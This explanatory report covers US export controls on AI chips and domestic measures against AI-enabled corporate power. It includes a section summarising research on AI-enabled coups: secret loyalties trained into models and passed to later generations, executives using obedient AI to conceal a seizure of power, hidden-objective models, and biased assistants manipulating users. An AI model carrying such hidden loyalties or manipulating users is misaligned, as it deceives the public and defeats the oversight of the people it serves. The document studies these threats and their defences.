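# Export controls and domestic measures as tools against AI-enabled corporate power

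## The two concerns and the two kinds of policy

Export controls and domestic measures are two kinds of policy that governments apply to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign persons. A domestic measure is a law or rule that binds companies in their home country, whoever their customers are. The main examples are competition law, taxes, safety regulation and corporate governance duties.

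Two concerns lie behind these policies. One is that a rival state gains a decisive advantage in AI, large enough that other countries could no longer defend themselves against it. The other is corporate power concentration, in which a company, or the few people who run it, gains economic or political power that rivals, courts, voters and governments can no longer check. The companies at issue are mostly frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and their suppliers of compute, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) needed to train and run models.

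Either problem can occur without the other. Concern about a rival state centers on the capability lead, which is the gap, usually measured in months, between one country's best AI and its nearest rival's. Concern about a company centers on its power within its own society, which a lead over other countries does not determine. The United States could stay well ahead of China while one American developer escaped anyone's control, and China could catch up without any American company gaining power.

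### Export controls

The American export control system matters most for AI, because American companies design the leading AI chips and train the strongest models. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) dates the system's modern form to 1940, when Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment. A 1949 act extended controls into peacetime and named three purposes: protecting the domestic economy, furthering foreign policy and guarding national security. The economic purpose was to keep scarce goods at home so that foreign demand did not push up prices, not to limit American companies.

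The current statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no expiry date. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), which sets out the act's aims, allows the government to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy. The government may use them only as far as necessary to significantly further American foreign policy or to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential. Neither purpose concerns the power of American companies at home.

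The State Department licenses exports of munitions, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips are dual-use, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for them. A licence is the bureau's permission for a transaction, and most exports do not need one.

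The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, the official overview of the rules, describes four ways a licence requirement can arise. The item may appear on the Commerce Control List, in which case a chart shows which destinations require a licence. A licence may also be required because of what the item will be used for (the end use) or who finally receives it (the end user). Embargoes cover virtually everything sent to countries such as Cuba. An order may also bar dealings with a particular person who has lost the privilege of exporting.

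Export policy on AI relies heavily on end-user controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses its Entity List to name parties that it reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. Other end-user rules cover whole classes of company. The Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of a group of countries that includes China. This rule, which dates from November 2023, applies wherever the company itself is located, so it also covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country.

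"Export" has a wider meaning in these rules than in ordinary speech. American goods generally remain subject to the rules when a foreign buyer resells them. The rules also cover some foreign-made products, either because they contain more than a small share of controlled American content or because they are made directly with specified American technology or production equipment.

An export can occur even when nothing leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the sharing of controlled technology or source code with a foreign national in the United States. If an American chip designer hires a foreign engineer and shows them controlled designs, the law treats this as a shipment to the engineer's home country, and the employer needs a licence if a real shipment there would need one. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or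 permanent residents. Most cases arise in employment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, so this is one way that law about foreign countries affects the daily running of a domestic company.

The bureau can also impose a licence requirement on one named company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice that the recipient now needs a licence to export something. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that the bureau has increasingly used such letters in recent years. Two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, received them in April 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that the new requirement covered Nvidia's H20 chip and AMD's MI308, and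 that the government told Nvidia it would last "for the indefinite future". In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent such a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them.

### Domestic measures

No single statute or agency governs domestic measures. They fall into four groups, each acting on a different part of a company's power.

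Competition law acts on a company's position among its rivals. It restricts mergers, agreements between competitors and conduct that shuts others out. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that an AI crash like those of the railway age could let the dominant firms absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. Large AI companies have also sought an exemption from competition law so that they can hold talks on safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) oppose the exemption and call the request "a ruse".

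Taxes act on wealth and therefore on the influence it can buy. Safety regulation acts on the product. A government may require tests before a developer releases a model, and may block the release if the model fails. Corporate governance rules act on how decisions are made inside the company, such as who may overrule a chief executive and whom the directors answer to.

The families of domestic measures all apply whether or not a developer has foreign customers. A tax on profits applies to a developer that sells only at home, while an export control would barely affect that developer if its staff and users were all American. Domestic measures also have limits, since an American merger rule cannot keep a foreign government from training a model in its own data centre.

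### A ranking of actors, with remedies

Two essays by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, match possible abusers of AI to remedies more explicitly than most texts do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks who might use powerful AI to seize or entrench power. He defines powerful AI as systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies at once. He looks for actors with the most access to AI, the most existing political power, or a record of repression, and ranks four "in order of severity".

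Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, arguing that China is second to the United States in AI and has an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. Democracies that lead in AI come next. He wants them to have AI for defence, but points out that their safeguards against using an army or a spy service on the population could fail when a handful of people can operate the tools. Third are non-democratic countries with large data centres, whose governments could seize the machines and run frontier models on them, though they could not advance the frontier themselves.

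Amodei lists AI companies fourth, which he calls "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. These companies control large data centres, know best how to use their models and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what an AI autocracy would need would be illegal for a company to build, or would at least look very suspicious. He thinks some of it remains possible, and gives the example of a company using its products to manipulate its users.

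The remedies differ in both strength and kind. Amodei wants to ban selling chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, which he calls "perhaps the most important single action we can take". His reason is that he estimates China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. He proposes arming democracies with AI while drawing hard lines at domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI. None of his five defences singles out the non-democratic countries with data centres, although an export licence can apply to any destination.

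Amodei's proposal for companies, the fourth actor, is much softer than the ban on sales to the first. He says that companies and their ties to government "should be carefully watched", because ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud and is unlikely to be enough. He suggests that companies might publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, not to let single individuals use large amounts of compute unaccountably, and not to use their products for propaganda in their own favour.

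That contrast slightly understates his concern about companies, because he treats the power of money in a separate chapter on the economy. There he compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth reached about 2 per cent of American economic output. The same share now would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already holds roughly $700 billion. Amodei argues that democracy loses something it depends on if a small group can steer policy with its wealth while ordinary workers lose their economic leverage. His main answer is progressive taxation, general or aimed at AI companies.

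In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei keeps the same division and proposes firmer domestic measures. He puts chip controls under geopolitics, where he wants a coalition of democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. He discusses company power in the chapter on the state and civil liberties, citing the East India Company as a precedent for a firm that took on the features of a state. He proposes two responses to company power. The first is regulation modelled on aviation, in which outside experts would test models above a compute threshold and the government could block the dangerous ones. The second is more separation of power inside AI companies than private firms usually have. He gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent governance body, as one example.

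The first answer has a gap, because Amodei would limit the government's blocking power to four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A model could pass on all four and still serve a company that wanted to dominate its market or its government. The regulation he offers to "rein in companies" therefore restrains what their models can do to the public far more than it restrains the companies' own power. By November he had moved further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei now proposes for legislation, including outside evaluators with "employee-like access" and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

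Amodei has a stake in both kinds of policy. Anthropic sells models, not chips, so chip controls don't reduce its sales, and they leave its Chinese competitors with less compute. Safety rules would bind Anthropic as well, which counts in his favour, but a large developer can usually afford compliance more easily than a small one. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American developers are warning of risk just as their commercial advantage is being reduced by cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company's support for regulation draws accusations of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

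Others dispute the ranking itself. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that autocracy is an internal feature of a country, and that what matters to foreigners is whether a state is aggressive beyond its borders. Amodei has a partial reply, since he thinks AI-enabled repression is worth preventing even if it never spreads, but that is more a reason to care about Chinese citizens than to fear for American ones. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely on AI, agrees with him on export controls but rejects the "aggressively adversarial framing". The UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that Amodei treats the commercial race as an outside force when leaders like him choose to take part in it. If that is right, companies may deserve a higher place on his list.

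### Three questions for every tool

A policy often binds a different party from the one it is meant to weaken. A chip export control binds the exporter, usually an American company, and weakens a foreign buyer beyond the reach of American law. A merger rule or a testing requirement, by contrast, binds the company whose power is the concern.

Policies differ in which route to power they block. Withholding chips from China reduces a rival state's supply of compute, but it does not constrain a domestic company that gains power through its wealth, its hold on customers or its private use of unreleased models. A tax may reduce that company's wealth without affecting its use of those models.

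Every licence requirement gives officials some power over a company's business, and they have more of it when the rule is vague. The Bureau of Industry and Security defends its long technical lists by arguing that vaguer criteria would leave exporters more dependent on its officials' rulings. A letter to one company offers less of that protection. In August 2025, after the government arranged to take a share of revenue from chip sales to China, a former adviser to the bureau, Jeannette Chu, asked how it would make sure that licences still depended on "facts and merit", as Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reports. Other agencies did not review the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, and the bureau's head told Congress that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Domestic regulators can acquire the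 same kind of discretion. Amodei would let the government block a model's release, so he also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

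## How AI could give a company power beyond its market

A company that dominates its market can raise prices and shut out rivals, and competition authorities can measure that dominance. But the company still needs employees to do its work, customers who could go elsewhere, and a government that lets it operate. Advanced AI could weaken each of these checks by giving the company a runaway lead in research, more wealth, hidden control of AI systems, influence over people's beliefs, or leverage over a government that depends on it as a supplier.

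*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers most of these routes. Hadshar also co-wrote the main study of AI-enabled coups, and knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem. The arguments therefore come from a small, closely connected group, and most rest on reasoning, with little measurement. The exception is automated research, which outside evaluators have now tried to measure.

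### From faster research to a lasting lead

One route to such power begins when a developer's AI can do much of the work of building the next model. A company with slightly better models then improves them faster than its rivals can, and the gap widens with each generation. Amodei calls the possible result a "runaway advantage". He worries most about an authoritarian country getting it, but the same mechanism would work for a company.

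The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

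The main measure is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

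Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers speed up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but concludes that they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

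A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not take part in the assessment, estimates that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms need both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models.

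Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration AI itself has caused. He models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone raises the pace by about 46 per cent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The disagreement matters for corporate power because chips are a physical input that suppliers can withhold and governments can restrict. Tadepalli takes his result as support for rules limiting research compute.

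Faster progress at one company also does not necessarily mean that its lead is growing. METR mainly compared Anthropic with its own past, and if every developer sped up equally, their order might not change. A lead of fixed length would still become more valuable, because at twice the old pace, a developer three months ahead has an advantage that used to take six months to build.

The feedback would weaken if new ideas became harder to find faster than AI could add research labour, if compute for experiments ran short, or if rivals copied each improvement quickly. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

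### Wealth and political influence

A company's owners can gain political influence through their wealth even if the company lacks a large technical lead. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI systems take over much of that work, part of this income shifts from workers to the companies that supply the systems, and then to their shareholders, who can spend it on lobbying and political campaigns. The workers who are replaced also lose the bargaining power that came from being necessary to the economy.

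Musk's fortune is already larger relative to the American economy than Rockefeller's was, and Amodei points out that this happened before AI had most of its economic effect. Amodei can imagine AI companies, chip companies and perhaps the firms that build on them earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion, with some personal fortunes well into the trillions.

These figures measure wealth, and it is harder to document that wealth leads to control of policy. Very rich people often want different things and spend money against one another. Amodei's evidence for political influence is mixed. He cites the American government's support for what he considers extreme anti-regulatory policies, which is consistent with companies influencing the government. But he also cites technology companies' reluctance to criticise the government, which suggests that they are afraid of it.

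Taxation could interrupt this route before profits become private fortunes. Competition could interrupt it earlier by passing the gains to customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects fierce competition from open-source models to keep AI prices below the value of the service. But lower prices would not necessarily help workers. If the customers are businesses that replace their staff with AI, the gains go to the owners of those businesses.

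### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more direct threat to the state in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order, but a leader with a large enough AI workforce could do without those people.

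The study identifies three risk factors. An institution's leaders could openly train its AI systems to obey them personally. A developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve their users. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to certain capabilities.

The threat from a company would begin with internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, inside the company. A chief executive could replace employees with obedient AI systems, leaving fewer people able to object or report wrongdoing. The executive could then have those systems build a hidden loyalty to the executive into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. If governments and armed forces eventually adopted the company's systems, the executive would have hidden influence inside institutions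 that the company does not formally control. An executive with exclusive access to much stronger models could also use them to plan a seizure of power and conceal the loyalties.

Parts of this already exist in mild forms. Developers use internal models that the public cannot, and the productivity reports that Cotra cites concern these models. Researchers have also trained models with hidden objectives as a proof of concept, though 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. Examiners might be able to keep them easy to detect by looking for suspicious training data, studying a model's internal workings and testing its behaviour in many situations. Detection would be much harder if the company gave auditors too little access, or if its AI were far ahead of any tool they could use. A secret loyalty is therefore more dangerous in a company that already has a long lead.

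The military version also requires armies to let autonomous systems use lethal force. The 80,000 Hours profile cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Small forces have overthrown governments elsewhere, as 60 soldiers did in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, but they succeed because other forces choose not to intervene. A plotter would also have to trust the AI, which might have goals of its own.

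Forethought proposes to block this route before any one developer's systems run critical institutions. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person would direct enough of it to stage a coup. Developers would give several independent parties access to their strongest capabilities and audit their models for secret loyalties.

### Influence over what people know and believe

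People who might resist a company's growing power first have to understand what it is doing. AI could distort that understanding when large numbers of people, including officials, rely on a few companies' systems for news and advice. A company could train its assistant to favour its interests, or a bias could arise by accident because nobody checked for it. Small biases across millions of conversations could make a merger look harmless or a proposed law look unworkable. 80,000 Hours also describes lobbying campaigns in which AI tailors arguments and offers of help to each member of Congress.

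Secrecy and speed could have a similar effect without any manipulation. If a company's capabilities change every few weeks and outsiders learn about them months later, legislators will debate outdated facts. The METR assessment is a small example, since the public has the evaluators' conclusions but not most of their strongest evidence. Anthropic had plausible commercial and safety reasons for the redactions, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement and on the company's decision to give METR access.

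There is much less evidence of deliberate manipulation by an AI company. Amodei cites "AI psychosis", in which heavy chatbot use accompanies delusions, and romantic attachments to chatbots as signs that current models can influence people strongly. He expects an assistant with years of information about a user to have far more influence. These cases show effects on some users, but they do not show that a company could steer public opinion in its favour. 80,000 Hours calls interference with public understanding the least studied of the dynamics it covers, and says people's existing defences against persuasion may be quite good.

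Competition between assistants would make bias easier to notice, because a user could ask another company's model the same question. Disclosure rules and whistleblower protections would reduce secrecy. Such measures have to come early, because people who have lost reliable sources of information may not know that the measures are needed.

### Governments that depend on AI companies

Besides needing votes, governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people do more productive work and pay more tax. This reason would weaken if automation removed most of that work and AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue. Officials would then have more to lose from upsetting a handful of companies than from neglecting millions of voters. Elections might continue, but policy could change too quickly between them for voters to have much influence.

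A government could come to depend on AI companies for services as well as revenue. If it uses one company's AI to draft policy, manage its data and run its security, it cannot easily punish that company or switch to another. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a scenario about a fictional American company called Apex AI. By 2032 in the scenario, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and a government council that relies on Apex's systems makes the main decisions about AI. The president considers blocking a merger that would put 60 per cent of American AI compute under one owner. According to the council's economic models, blocking it risks collapse and China overtaking the United States, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped.

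Nothing close to this exists yet. Amodei sees an early form of it in the large share of American economic growth that AI data centres already provide, which ties the government's interests to those of technology companies. But growth from building data centres still falls far short of paying most of a government's bills. Officials can also still act against a leading developer, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic.

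Governments could avoid dependence by buying from several providers and by building technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, as Forethought recommends. A broad tax base would help too. But stronger public control could let officials seize power themselves.

### A worked example: one company outgrows the world

In an extreme version of the economic argument, a company grows too large for existing institutions to constrain. Suppose a company produces 1 per cent of world output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. If world output starts at 100, then after *t* years the company produces 2^*t* and everyone else produces 99 × 1.03^*t*. The company's output equals everyone else's when (2/1.03)^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(2/1.03), or about 6.9 years.

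| Year | Company's output | Rest of the world's output | Company's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 115 | 22% |
| 7 | 128 | 122 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 133 | 89% |

The company looks small for most of this period. After five years it produces just over a fifth of total output, but two years later it produces more than everyone else combined. A company that started slightly smaller, at 0.6 per cent, would take only about nine months longer to reach the same share.

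Even 0.6 per cent is too high as a starting point. 80,000 Hours divides the revenue of Walmart, the company with the highest sales, by world output. But revenue includes the cost of goods Walmart buys from others, while output counts only the value a company adds.

Fast growth on its own is plausible. Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But these companies grew from a small base by selling to a much larger economy. A company that already produced a fifth of world output could not keep doubling its sales to customers whose incomes rose by 3 per cent a year. To keep growing that fast, it would have to use more and more of its output to expand itself, by building factories, robots and power plants.

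In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson supposes that a company has a temporary monopoly on frontier AI and therefore controls nearly all of the world's effective intellectual labour. It still needs physical capital, and the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of it. To overtake that total in the nine months before rivals caught up, a company starting with $1 trillion would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about one year, which would require the monopoly to last almost nine years. He later added that faster doubling now seemed more plausible to him, because AI might improve greatly before the physical expansion began.

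The assumption that the rest of the world grows by only 3 per cent is also fragile. Other companies would buy the leader's services, copy its methods and grow faster. If the rest of the world grew by 50 per cent a year, the leader would need about 16 years to match it, and if the rest of the world also doubled every year, the leader would never catch up. For the leader to outgrow the world, governments would also have to not intervene throughout, even though industrial capacity on that scale could be turned into military power. Davidson concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't.

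### Reasons power may stay distributed

Competition is the most immediate obstacle to a single dominant company. Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year while Anthropic's has grown about tenfold, so an early lead in sales has not stopped a rival from growing faster. Customers can also switch suppliers. Competition does less to protect workers, since automation can shift income to owners of capital whichever company wins.

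Ideas also spread quickly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, as Forethought points out, and OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a performance graph. Companies that sell access to a model also let rivals train on its answers. Much of AI's economic value depends on factories and workers in many countries, so a developer has to share some of its gains to use them.

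These leaks might slow once AI replaces human researchers. One commenter in *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that if AI did all of a company's sensitive work, spies and departing employees could no longer leak its secrets. That is a reason to watch closely how companies use AI internally, although rivals could still learn from any product the company sold.

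Voters, courts, journalists, rival companies and most people in power would lose if one company escaped control, so they share an interest in stopping it. Whether they would act in time depends on how fast AI improves and how much outsiders can see. 80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power far from certain but likely enough to be a serious concern.

A wider group of experts shares that concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which participants see one another's ratings and reasons and can revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds. They rated the severity of power centralisation at 3.47 out of 5, when the highest score for any risk was 3.49. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from it by late 2030 at 18 per cent if current practices continued,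 and at 11 per cent if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. It was one of the three main concerns for 23.5 per cent of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

The 18 per cent figure covers more than the chance of a company escaping democratic control. The study's definition of power centralisation includes any group that gains power through AI, including a government, and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. The figure is an average of subjective judgements, with a confidence interval of roughly 12 to 25 per cent.

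Comparing the risks may be more informative. With precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive races between developers fell from about 17 to 7 per cent, a larger drop than for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues report that experts attributed the persistence of several risks, including power centralisation, to economies of scale in compute, the self-reinforcing benefits of access to models, and feedback between commercial and political power.

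### Where each route could be interrupted

| Route | Starting condition | Point of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research creates a large lead | AI does much of the research, and the company can buy compute for experiments | While faster research still needs more chips and rivals can still copy the results |
| Wealth becomes political influence | Income moves from workers to the owners of AI and related companies | When profits become private fortunes, or when owners spend those fortunes on politics |
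| Secret loyalties and exclusive access | A few people control models much stronger than anyone else's | During internal deployment, before armies and governments adopt the systems |
| Influence over knowledge and beliefs | People and officials rely on a few companies' AI for information | While users can compare rival assistants and outsiders can examine the companies |
| Government dependence | AI companies supply a large share of revenue or essential services | When governments sign contracts and set taxes, before switching supplier becomes impractical |

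## How export controls work and what they do to the gap between countries

A government that wants to slow another country's AI can restrict its access to chips. It can do little about ideas, which spread through papers and job moves, or about published models, which anyone can copy almost for free. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods, a developer needs tens of thousands of them to train a frontier model, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the strongest chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of these machines.

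American export controls cover both advanced chips and the machines that make them. The first such rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to send China certain advanced chips, computers containing them, and items meant for a Chinese supercomputer. It also restricted chip-making equipment. The bureau justified the rule by citing China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which makes civilian technology available to the armed forces. Companies complained that they had too little notice. The bureau replied in a second rule, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

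### What the controls on machines do

Restrictions on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect than restrictions on chips, but they limit what China can build for itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, compares TSMC with SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC can print finer patterns on its older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this slows production and raises costs. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, can also make its chips larger, but larger chips are more likely to contain defects, so more of them go to waste.

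For now, memory limits Huawei's production more than transistors do. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and Chinese factories produce little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. About 510,000 of them, or a third, depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

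### How thresholds decide which chips need a licence

The rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that both had processing performance equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, a figure given in Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of their processing power.

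In 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test makes it harder to get round the limit by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones. Export Compliance Daily reported that the bureau wanted to cover chips that fell below the old limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

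| Rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second | Licence needed for China |
| October 2023, upper tier | TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92 | Licence needed for China and many other countries |
| October 2023, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence needed, unless the exporter qualifies for an exception by notifying the bureau |
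| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Case-by-case review of exports to China |
| November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total, in a data centre serving companies with Chinese parents | Licence needed for the chips, wherever the data centre is |

Chip designers can use any published threshold to work out what they can still sell. Nvidia's H20 had a TPP of about 2,370, just under the lower tier's 2,400, and its density was below 3.2, so it needed no licence until the government imposed a requirement by letter in April 2025. The H20 also had fast memory, which TPP does not measure but which matters when a model is answering users. The January 2026 rule does cover memory. Its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which are about 20,900 and 6,000 gigabytes a second.

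### From near-certain refusal to case-by-case review

For most of this period, a company that applied to send advanced chips to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials would refuse unless they found a strong reason to approve. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to many other countries, mainly to stop chips from reaching China through them. For most of those countries, officials presumed approval unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

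The Biden administration went much further in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up worldwide licensing for chips, with rules that varied by country tier, and controlled the parameters of some advanced unpublished models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, but did not formally withdraw it for another 18 months.

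The next change loosened the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing power, so its total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the limit that has applied since 2022.

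An exporter must meet several conditions to get this review. It must certify that the Chinese order will not delay deliveries to American customers or divert factory capacity from their chips. Its shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year.

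The same rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. An H200 going to Beijing therefore has a better chance of approval than one going to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

### Reaching products made abroad

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most of the trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead relies on its foreign direct product rules, which cover goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, as used in nearly every advanced chip factory.

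The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* contains a foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which applies to foreign-made chips going anywhere in the world. This rule also covers chip-production technology developed by a company with a Chinese parent, such as the plans a Chinese designer sends to a factory abroad. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the use of foreign direct product rules and tightened controls on chip-making equipment.

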